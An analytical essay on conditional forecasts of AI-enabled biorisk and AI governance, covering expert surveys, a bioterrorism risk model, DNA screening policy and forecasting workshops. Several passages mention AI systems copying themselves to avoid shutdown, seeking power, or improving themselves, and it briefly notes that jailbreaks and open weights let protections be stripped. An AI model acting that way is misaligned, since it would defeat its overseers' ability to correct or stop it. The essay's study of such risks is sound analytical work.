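Karger and colleagues would combine proxies with reciprocal scoring in a procedure they call shadowing. Forecasters who answer a question that will take years to settle also predict the other team's median answer. The organiser pays for the second forecast at once and keeps the first to score when the outcome is known. Karger and colleagues advise trusting agreement between forecasters only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real events. Shadowing would supply that evidence for outcomes five or ten years away, and an organiser could then check whether agreement becomes less useful as the deadline gets more distant.

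## Forecasts about biosecurity safeguards

In its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It chose a date this close so that the forecasts could be checked within a few years. But a single year is a weak test of such small probabilities. If the true risk is 1.5%, there is a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic happens, and a forecaster who answered 0.3% will then score slightly better than one who answered 1.5%. Readers therefore have to judge these forecasts mainly by whether they are consistent with each other and how they compare with estimates made in other ways.

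### The survey of experts

The institute recruited 22 superforecasters and 46 experts, compared with 14 biorisk experts in its 2022 tournament. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, 27 of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others in only one. Of all the experts, 78% had a doctorate.

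Participants first estimated the risk with no condition imposed. They then considered 13 scenarios about the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some of these supposed that a model had achieved a certain test result in the first quarter of 2026. Participants also supposed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and estimated how much safeguards would then help. The median expert gave these answers:

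| Condition | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the experts saw much more danger from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, although those questions were about much larger death tolls.

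The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. The interval indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how widely the experts disagreed. A large enough group can have a fairly stable median even if its answers range from 0.001% to 10%.

The median risk is lower in the third row of the table than in the second, which is surprising because the third row's condition sounds more dangerous. It supposes that half of all non-experts can actually make a virus, whereas the high test score in the second row shows that a model can answer questions. The answers are not strictly contradictory, because neither condition implies the other and the medians may come from different people. Several other capabilities also produced similar medians, so perhaps the experts took each condition as a sign that AI had become much more useful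 to attackers than they expected, and gave roughly the same answer whatever the details.

### A condition that came true early

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. The survey's condition required a model to match the best of five teams, which is harder than matching the average virologist.

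Most participants expected no model to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared o3 with the teams and found that it had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on questions about biological threats that require long written answers.

The averaging formula for the baseline gives a rough check on how surprised an expert should have been by the test result. If she put the baseline risk at 0.3% and the risk given the result at 1.5%, she could have given the result at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5) of happening by early 2026. That maximum assumes she saw no risk without the result. If she put the risk without it at 0.2%, she must have given the result about an 8% chance, which is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2). Both chances are consistent with expecting the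 result after 2030, although 0.3% and 1.5% are medians and may not belong to the same expert.

An expert with these numbers who learns only that the condition has been met should raise her forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. The study's published baseline would then be five times too low. The early date might justify an even higher forecast, because attackers would have nearly a year longer to use the capability than the question assumed.

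But she has learned other things. In early 2025, someone who expected the result after 2030 would have had to imagine AI progress running years faster than she expected for the result to arrive by 2026. She may have pictured models that were also much better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. If the test score arrived early and the practical help did not, 1.5% is too high for the world she is in. This is again the evidential reading of a condition, applied to a technical capability instead of a treaty.

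A forecaster would be right to lower her conditional forecast if she found that the test is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, but not merely because the condition had come true and 1.5% now seemed alarming. Other forecasters do not seem to have adopted the higher figure. In a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), the median forecast for a similar outcome in 2028 was again 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. The median fell to 0.2% after a laboratory trial with novices. The institute did not put the question to the same panel, so we can't tell whether the original experts would have moved to 1.5%.

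### Two safeguards and one number

The safeguards that lowered the risk to 0.4% came in two parts. First, governments would require the most advanced AI models to have closed weights, meaning that the company doesn't share the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies would also protect these models against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get answers that a model is supposed to refuse. Second, major economies would require screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them.

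In its headline finding, the institute mentions the jailbreaking protections and the screening law but omits closed weights, which matter because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it to remove its protections. A reader who saw only the headline might think that better refusals by a few companies' models would satisfy the first part.

Together, the two parts lower the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. Since the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this would save at least 850 lives in expectation in that year. The institute also reports that the two parts brought the risk close to the baseline when AI had enabled 10% of non-experts instead of half.

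These figures probably understate how much the median expert thought the safeguards would reduce the risk, because her 1.25% already allows for some chance of adoption. If she put that chance at 30%, for example, her risk without the safeguards would be (1.25 − 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about 1.6%, and the safeguards would cut it by 75%. The figures could instead overstate the effect if she took adoption as a sign that governments were careful in other ways, such as inspecting laboratories.

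The 0.4% figure does not show how much screening and the restrictions on models each contribute. If they worked equally well and independently, each would multiply the risk by about 0.57. Screening might instead multiply it by 0.4 and the restrictions by 0.8, or the other way round, and the combined multiplier would still be 0.32. A legislature voting on a screening law alone could not tell from the 0.4% figure whether the law would cut the risk by 60% or by 20%.

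The small gap between 0.4% and the 0.3% baseline also doesn't show that safeguards make AI harmless. Screening would stop some attackers who get no help from AI, so the risk with screening but without the new capability might be well below 0.3%. In that case, AI would still add danger, and the safeguards would only offset it. However, neither safeguard does much about accidents in legitimate laboratories. If participants counted those as human-caused epidemics, part of the remaining 0.4% was risk that neither policy could reduce.

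### A risk built up from steps

Asking for the whole risk at once leaves the role of each safeguard hidden. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a similar risk by dividing it into steps. Luca Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He considers attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, and counts an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six quantities:

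Expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share able to make a virus × share able to carry out the rest of the plan × share who try that year × chance that an attack starts an epidemic × deaths if it does

He estimates some of these separately for people with different training, because a change that barely helps a specialist may help a beginner a great deal. His scenario has two conditions. A randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. AI also helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. The inputs that differ most between the groups are these:

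| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, AI scenario | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

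In the scenario, the PhDs' contribution to the risk doubles because twice as many of them could make a virus. The graduates' contribution rises 22-fold because 11 times as many could do it and they try twice as often. Most of the extra risk therefore comes from people with some scientific education but no specialist training.

Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than the specialists who already have it. He thinks about one attack in five would start an epidemic. The model therefore implies a successful release about once every 130 years at the baseline and once every 20 years in the scenario.

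Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The additional 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion in damage, which Righetti notes would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI could also help attackers identify new dangerous pathogens, he estimates 50,000 expected deaths.

All these figures are very uncertain. His 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the annual chance in the scenario and 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths. The figure of 14,000 deaths is the median. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the average, which is probably several times higher because the worst estimates are so far above the median.

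The quality of the evidence varies by step. Righetti rates it high for the number of people, which he estimates from records of degrees, ages and wealth, and for the possible death toll, for which past pandemics are a guide. He rates it low for laboratory success, the share of people who would try, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the share who would try produces a tenfold error in the result, even if the count of graduates is accurate.

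To estimate how many attackers would succeed, he also had to consider how long they would keep trying. He used case studies of terrorist plots, a dataset on how attackers prepare, and answers from the institute's survey. He checked these against studies of how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. His rule of thumb is that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to work for six weeks, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

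### Where safeguards enter the model

Restrictions on AI models would mainly reduce the chance of laboratory success. If they kept AI from teaching the necessary skills, the graduates' success rate would stay near 1% instead of rising to 11%. DNA screening would make the operational step harder, which covers obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. Righetti considers this step only moderately hard now, partly because some suppliers do not screen.

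Because the model multiplies its factors together, a screening law that halved every group's chance of operational success would halve the risk, from 1.0% to 0.5%. Without any restrictions on AI, returning the risk to the baseline of 0.15% would require the law to stop 85% of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. If restrictions on AI also cut the risk by 60%, screening would need to cut the remaining risk by only about 63%.

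Even a safeguard that attackers can get around may help by delaying them. Righetti's rule of thumb is that doubling the time an attack takes would cause about half of would-be attackers to give up. A conventional test of screening records whether someone eventually obtained the material, so it would not measure this benefit.

Righetti's summary table gives the same operational rates with and without AI. This is puzzling, because the scenario includes AI that helps attackers plan, which ought to make the operational step easier. The increase in risk comes from higher laboratory success and from more people trying. If AI also helped attackers get past suppliers' checks, the risk would be higher than 1.0%, and a law that relied on the checks suppliers use today would prevent less of it.

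### The reviewers' estimates

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% a year at the baseline to 0.6% in the scenario, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This increase in risk, about sixfold, was close to Righetti's sevenfold. The summary on GovAI's page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths.

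The reviewers' agreement only modestly supports Righetti's estimates. The report they reviewed already contained those estimates, and people asked for a number usually stay close to one they have just seen. A stronger test would be to give reviewers the definitions and the evidence, and collect their estimates before showing them Righetti's.

### Comparing the model with the survey

A new AI capability raises the risk from 0.3% to between 1.25% and 1.5% in the survey, and from 0.15% to 1.0% in the model. These results appear to agree, but they are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey for some of his inputs and the institute helped him survey his reviewers.

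The survey and the model also differ in scope. The survey covered human-caused epidemics in general, including attacks by states and large groups, while the model covers only very small groups. Their different death thresholds have little effect on the comparison, since Righetti expects about 95% of the epidemics in his model to kill more than 100,000 people. If both baselines are right, small groups account for almost half of the experts' 0.3%, which leaves about 0.16% a year for all government programmes, terrorist organisations and, if they count, laboratory accidents. Someone who thinks those are the greater danger should conclude that either the experts' baseline is too low or Righetti's is too high.

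Righetti and the surveyed experts disagree most clearly about how fast the risk grows as more people become able to make a virus. Righetti estimates a risk of 1.0% a year if an extra 10% of science graduates can make one. If the figure were half of all graduates, as in the survey's more extreme condition, and his other inputs stayed the same, the total would more than triple, to over 3% a year from small groups alone. The median expert gave 1.25% for half of non-experts.

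The experts may have believed that almost nobody who gained the skill would want to use it, so giving it to more people would add little risk. Or they may have started from their baseline of 0.3% and adjusted too little, as people often do when a condition is hard to imagine. The combined forecast fits both explanations. If the institute also asked its experts to estimate each step in Righetti's model, it could see whether they disagree with him about attackers' intentions or whether those estimates imply a higher risk than they forecast.

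A model also makes it easier to interpret the results causally, because Righetti can change the operational success rate and hold everything else fixed. He has published an interactive version where readers can do this with their own numbers. But in the model, if screening stops an attacker, the attack fails, whereas an expert making an overall judgement can allow for the chance that the attacker steals a pathogen instead.

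The model is more useful for choosing between safeguards because it shows which step each one acts on. The survey is a better guide to total risk because it includes attackers and accidents that the model leaves out. Neither has good evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and that number affects both results more than any detail of the safeguards.

### Which forecast applies in late 2026

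The 0.4% forecast applies only if both safeguards are in place, and screening rules in the United States are still partial. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has set up a screening system for federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. The attackers in Righetti's model are mostly private individuals without federal grants. The policy would affect them only if suppliers that set up checks for grant-funded customers extended the checks to everyone.

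A Senate bill would close much of this gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, as the survey's condition does. It would also set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test biosecurity tools, so that the rules could keep up with technology.

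Hopkins (2026) wrote in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, an August policy brief, that both parties and much of the industry support mandatory screening. But she listed gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies would gain too much influence over the rules among the obstacles. She recommended several ways to establish enforceable requirements, including using the government's purchasing power.

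Hopkins also describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The survey's condition was that major economies had made screening a legal requirement, so initiatives, guidelines and bills do not meet it. Because the United States is one of the largest economies, the condition cannot be met without a general American law, whatever Europe does. Hopkins expects that such a law would also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, which might achieve more than negotiating a treaty.

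The condition on AI models is further from being met. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that anyone can use and adapt open models in private, outside any regulatory regime, though the most advanced systems, which are mostly closed, are more likely to help someone create something new. But the model that matched the virologists dates from April 2025, so an open model could trail the leaders by more than a year and still have the capability that experts associated with a 1.5% risk. Governments also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a requirement adopted now would apply only to later models.

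The survey's closest figure to the present situation is 1.5%, though it is not an exact match. The virology condition has come true, subject to the doubts about what the test result means, and the full set of safeguards is not in place. The 1.25% forecast applies only if half of non-experts have a practical ability that nobody has demonstrated. Some suppliers screen voluntarily and many AI companies restrict dangerous answers, but the experts presumably expected this when they gave their forecasts, so lowering the figure for those measures would count them twice.

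A senator deciding how to vote on Cotton's bill needs forecasts of the risk in 2028 with and without compulsory American screening, given the AI models that now exist and with open weights still available. The survey's combined figure also includes the effect of restrictions that the bill does not contain. Righetti's model can isolate the effect of screening, but someone would first have to estimate how many attackers the law would stop, since some could buy from suppliers in countries without such a law.

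## Forecasts about AI governance

A legislator deciding whether to restrict AI development needs forecasts of the risk with the law and without it. The main forecasting studies of AI seldom provide these forecasts. They mostly use technical capabilities, accidents or rates of progress as conditions. Researchers chose many of these conditions for how much they would change forecasters' minds, not to find out which policies work.

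### Choosing conditions by what they would reveal

For the conditional-trees study of AI risk, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed each participant for about an hour. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their estimate. Interviewers usually asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would raise the estimate a lot. This format discouraged interviewees from proposing protective laws, because such a law should lower the risk and many people would give it less than a 10% chance of passing. Interviewers occasionally asked for events that would lower the estimate instead, for example when it was already very high.

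Eight superforecasters considered each of the 75 resulting questions for about a minute, then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions. They later rated ten more, most of them popular questions from forecasting websites. Only one of these 23 questions, one from a forecasting website about limits on computing power, concerned a policy meant to reduce the danger. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also answered random selections from the shortlist. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

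McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn about extinction from the answer. If U is extinction caused by AI and c is the event in the question, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for a yes-or-no outcome its formula is

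D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is zero if the forecaster doesn't change her mind, and it grows with the size of the change. The VOI formula weights each possible change by its probability.

McCaslin and colleagues divide each forecaster's result by the value of knowing for sure whether AI will cause extinction, because a forecaster who is almost certain that it will not has little left to learn. For a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of q, this value, the maximum possible, is −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q).

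One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, or some housing and jobs. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance. She put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall and at 10% if this happened. Her estimate of the risk if it did not happen must then be (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.

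If the event happens, D(10%, 0.1%) is 0.367, and multiplying by the 0.5% chance gives 0.00183. If it doesn't, D(0.05%, 0.1%) is only 0.00015, and multiplying by the 99.5% chance leaves this almost unchanged. The value of information is the sum, 0.00198. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question scores 25%, meaning that by her own estimates the answer would remove a quarter of her uncertainty about extinction.

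This forecaster accounts for most of the group's result. The question's average score was 3.6%, but the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. They gave the event a much higher probability, 18% on average, but most would hardly have changed their estimate of extinction if it happened.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
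|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response is ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of accounts, elections or services | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to make safe, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
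| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Limits on computing power (website question) | 0.1% | not asked |

The experts learned most from questions about whether researchers would develop "aligned" systems, which pursue the goals their developers intended, while the superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm. With so few people in each group, no difference between two questions was statistically significant.

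Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2.5% of the time. Some of the advantage comes from selection, because the superforecasters' own quick ratings helped decide which interview questions were shortlisted. The researchers chose the website questions for popularity, and people often follow a question because it is interesting in itself. Questions about AI-made films and chess scored zero when rounded to two decimal places, and one about robot football scored 0.02%.

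An event with a high score is worth watching for, but the scores are a poor guide to policy, because a policy that seems unlikely to pass will score low however well it would work. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.25% and believes that a treaty would halve it. If she gives the treaty an even chance of adoption, a question about it scores about 0.8%. If she gives it a 1% chance, the question scores 0.02%, no more than the one about robot football, even though the treaty would reduce the risk just as much if adopted. The low score for limits on computing power therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters thought such limits useless.

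McCaslin and colleagues also let interviewees include symptoms of danger, not only causes of extinction. This suits a warning system, but preventing a symptom may not reduce the danger.

Seven of the superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of four events: the first three in the table, and agreement among biologists that a pathogen capable of causing extinction would be feasible and cheap to make. They would put the risk at about 11 times their current estimate if all four happened, and about a third of it if none did. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates roughly fourfold since the main survey seven months or more earlier, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group expected most individual events to change its estimates by less than fourfold, so small differences in the scores are hard to trust. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the four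 most informative questions on Metaculus so that more people could forecast extinction with and without each event.

### Why worried and sceptical forecasters still disagree

The same eight superforecasters had taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration in the spring of 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change participants' minds about the danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

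Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The experts would be reassured by a negative finding, because AI would have progressed for several years without gaining this ability. Either result would narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but only by about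 one percentage point.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question may be able to resolve much more of the disagreement about risk, because people who would agree once they knew the answer would already disagree less. Suppose both groups would put the risk at 40% if some event happened by 2030 and at zero if it didn't, so that learning the answer would end their disagreement. For their estimates to be 20% and 0.12% today, one group would have to give the event a 50% chance and the other a 0.3% chance. Such a question would be hard to find, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future of AI.

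The two groups disagreed mainly about later decades. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

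They also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, which is partly a disagreement about policy. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their forecasts of catastrophe therefore already include some expected government action.

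People who disagree widely about the level of risk can still agree about policy. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This is reasonable for measures that are worth taking even at 1%. But the difference between 1% and 25% could still affect whether a measure with serious drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, is worth taking.

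### A workshop on AI policies

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, held a two-day workshop to forecast what AI policies would do. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy took part, with five or six answering a typical question. These are their median forecasts for outcomes with and without three American policies:

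| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Outcome | Without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | AI agents improve themselves | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls on models | 5% | AI agents improve themselves | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on computing power | 15% | More than ten leading developers in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

The proposed restrictions would stop language models from using their own APIs, the interfaces through which programs send them requests. Software such as Auto-GPT had just begun to turn models into agents by having them send requests to themselves, and participants worried that an agent could rewrite this software to make itself more capable. The export controls would make it illegal for Americans to release the code and weights of models above a certain power. In the second row, "without" means that the government adopts at most one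 of the two policies.

The forecast chance of self-improvement is 23 points lower, at 67%, if the government restricts APIs, and another seven points lower, at 60%, if it also adopts export controls. But the 67% includes cases where the government adopts both policies, and the adoption forecasts imply that these make up five out of seven cases where it restricts APIs. For the average to be 67%, the forecast for API restrictions alone must be 84.5%, since 5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 84.5% = 67%. API restrictions alone would therefore lower the chance by only 5.5 points. Most of the reduction would come from adding export controls, or from other features of the kind of government that adopts both.

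The participants may instead have answered 67% while imagining API restrictions alone. The medians are also unreliable, with only five or six people per question. But a policy-maker who can pass only one of the measures would draw opposite conclusions from the two interpretations.

Self-improvement also might not lead to a catastrophe. Participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Averaged over whether the policy is adopted, their chance of self-improvement was about 88%. If both forecasts have the same deadline, the chance of a catastrophe given self-improvement can be at most 2 / 88, or 2.3%. Lowering the chance of self-improvement by 23 points would then prevent at most 0.23 × 2.3%, or about half a percentage point of risk by 2030. The policy's benefit after 2030 might be much larger, but the workshop's figures don't cover it.

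Participants forecast how limits on computing power would affect the number of leading developers. Metaculus doesn't label the two figures, but its text implies that 68% is the one with limits, because participants thought that stopping the leaders from racing ahead would let others catch up. More competitors could intensify the race. The group that discussed this judged that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk, but Metaculus reports no number for the benefit. These figures seem to conflict with another forecast, in which participants expected about four developers at the forefront when AI first transforms the economy, with a middle range of two to seven. They may describe different dates, since transformative AI need not arrive in 2030.

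Some forecasts estimated the chance of a policy given an event, rather than the reverse. Participants gave limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if it didn't. A moderate catastrophe was any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Participants gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

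A forecast that treats the adoption of limits as evidence that a disaster has happened could make the limits look harmful. If a government has a 30% chance of imposing limits after a disaster and a 10% chance otherwise, a forecaster who thinks a disaster is as likely as not should raise her estimate from 50% to 75% when she learns that the government has imposed them.

### Forecasts of a treaty or a pause

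Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about large training runs. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI laboratories would jointly promise before 2027 to limit development or deployment. Metaculus does not report the risk of catastrophe under either agreement, so a diplomat could use these forecasts to judge how hard the negotiations would be, but not how valuable an agreement would be.

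One group also wrote a story about how a lasting pause could happen. In 2026, terrorists use a powerful model to blackmail politicians in several countries, with real and faked evidence that nobody can tell apart. Several politicians kill themselves and one is assassinated. The outrage leads the United States to propose a treaty banning training runs above a certain size. China, at least five years behind because of controls on chip exports, resists at first but joins in return for access to computing power. Governments then require chips that they can monitor and switch off remotely.

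This pause depends on a frightening incident, a small number of capable developers and an American lead over China. If forecasters imagine a treaty reached under these conditions, their forecasts will be of little use to a government considering one when China is close behind and no such incident has occurred. An organiser would also have to specify how long the pause lasts and what developers may do during it, since stopping large training runs for a year might only postpone a danger.

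The same applies to licensing and to liability for harm. A licence could require a developer to pass a serious safety test or only to fill in a form, and a liability law will deter a company only if the company expects to survive and have to pay damages.

### Slow and rapid progress

A much larger and more recent set of forecasts is conditional on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) in the ninth survey wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

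The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert answered as follows:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A legislator might want to use this gap to estimate the benefit of slowing AI down. Suppose a policy made rapid progress ten percentage points less likely and slow progress ten points more likely. If faster progress caused the whole gap, the policy would reduce the risk by 0.1 × (10% − 2%), or 0.8 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent at least 6.4 million expected deaths.

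Part of the gap is probably causal. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and a policy that slowed AI would give them more time. But the pace of progress also reflects how hard the technology is to build. If AI is still only an assistant in 2030 despite companies' best efforts, very powerful AI may be decades away, but if a law held it back, companies could build something much more dangerous soon after the law lapsed.

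Suppose the risk by 2100 is 1% if progress is slow because the technology is hard, and 7% if it is slow because of a law. An expert who thinks slow progress has a five-in-six chance of being due to technical difficulty will put the risk under slow progress at 5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 7%, or 2%, like the median expert. But a law that slowed rapid progress would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, not to 2%. If the law made rapid progress ten percentage points less likely, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.3 points instead of 0.8. The reduction would also be smaller if the law led to moderate rather than slow progress, but it could exceed 0.8 points if the law also required better safeguards.

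The panel's cybercrime forecasts show that experts treated the pace of AI progress partly as evidence about the near term. They predicted the losses that Americans would report to the FBI if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. The median forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, a difference that faster AI could well cause. But the forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion. A law passed in 2027 could change the pace of progress by 2030, but neither the law nor progress in 2028 or 2029 could affect crimes committed in 2026. The experts must have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly, or would be within months.

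The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for about two-thirds of it. If progress is slow, AI accounted for about 30% of the total, so the 2% risk from AI implies a total of roughly 7%. Other causes then contribute about 5% in either case, though calculations from group medians are rough. These medians give no sign that the experts expected faster AI to do much to prevent pandemics or wars, a benefit some people cite as a reason to speed it up.

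Experts who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity sometimes argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 2% and 10% forecasts therefore already reflect policies that the experts expected governments to adopt after such warnings, and a new law that only introduced those policies earlier would reduce risk by less than it seems.

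The panel did forecast one policy directly: whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that one of them would do so by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. Some who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate the use of models instead of their release.

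Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone interested in whether governments will act against dangerous models might have counted it.

The institute's summary does not include estimates of the risk of catastrophe with and without a restriction. To make such estimates, experts would have to separate the effect of a restriction from the danger that prompted it.

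### Risk forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Abaluck proposes using forecasts to decide when regulators should intervene. Several AI systems, which he calls evaluators, would read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in developing new models, followed by a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

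Many existing proposals require safeguards only after a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that the demonstrated abilities may be poor measures of danger, or may appear only after a company has passed a dangerous point that nobody was measuring. A forecast could provide a warning before that point. It could also change daily as evidence arrived, which would be hard for a panel of human forecasters.

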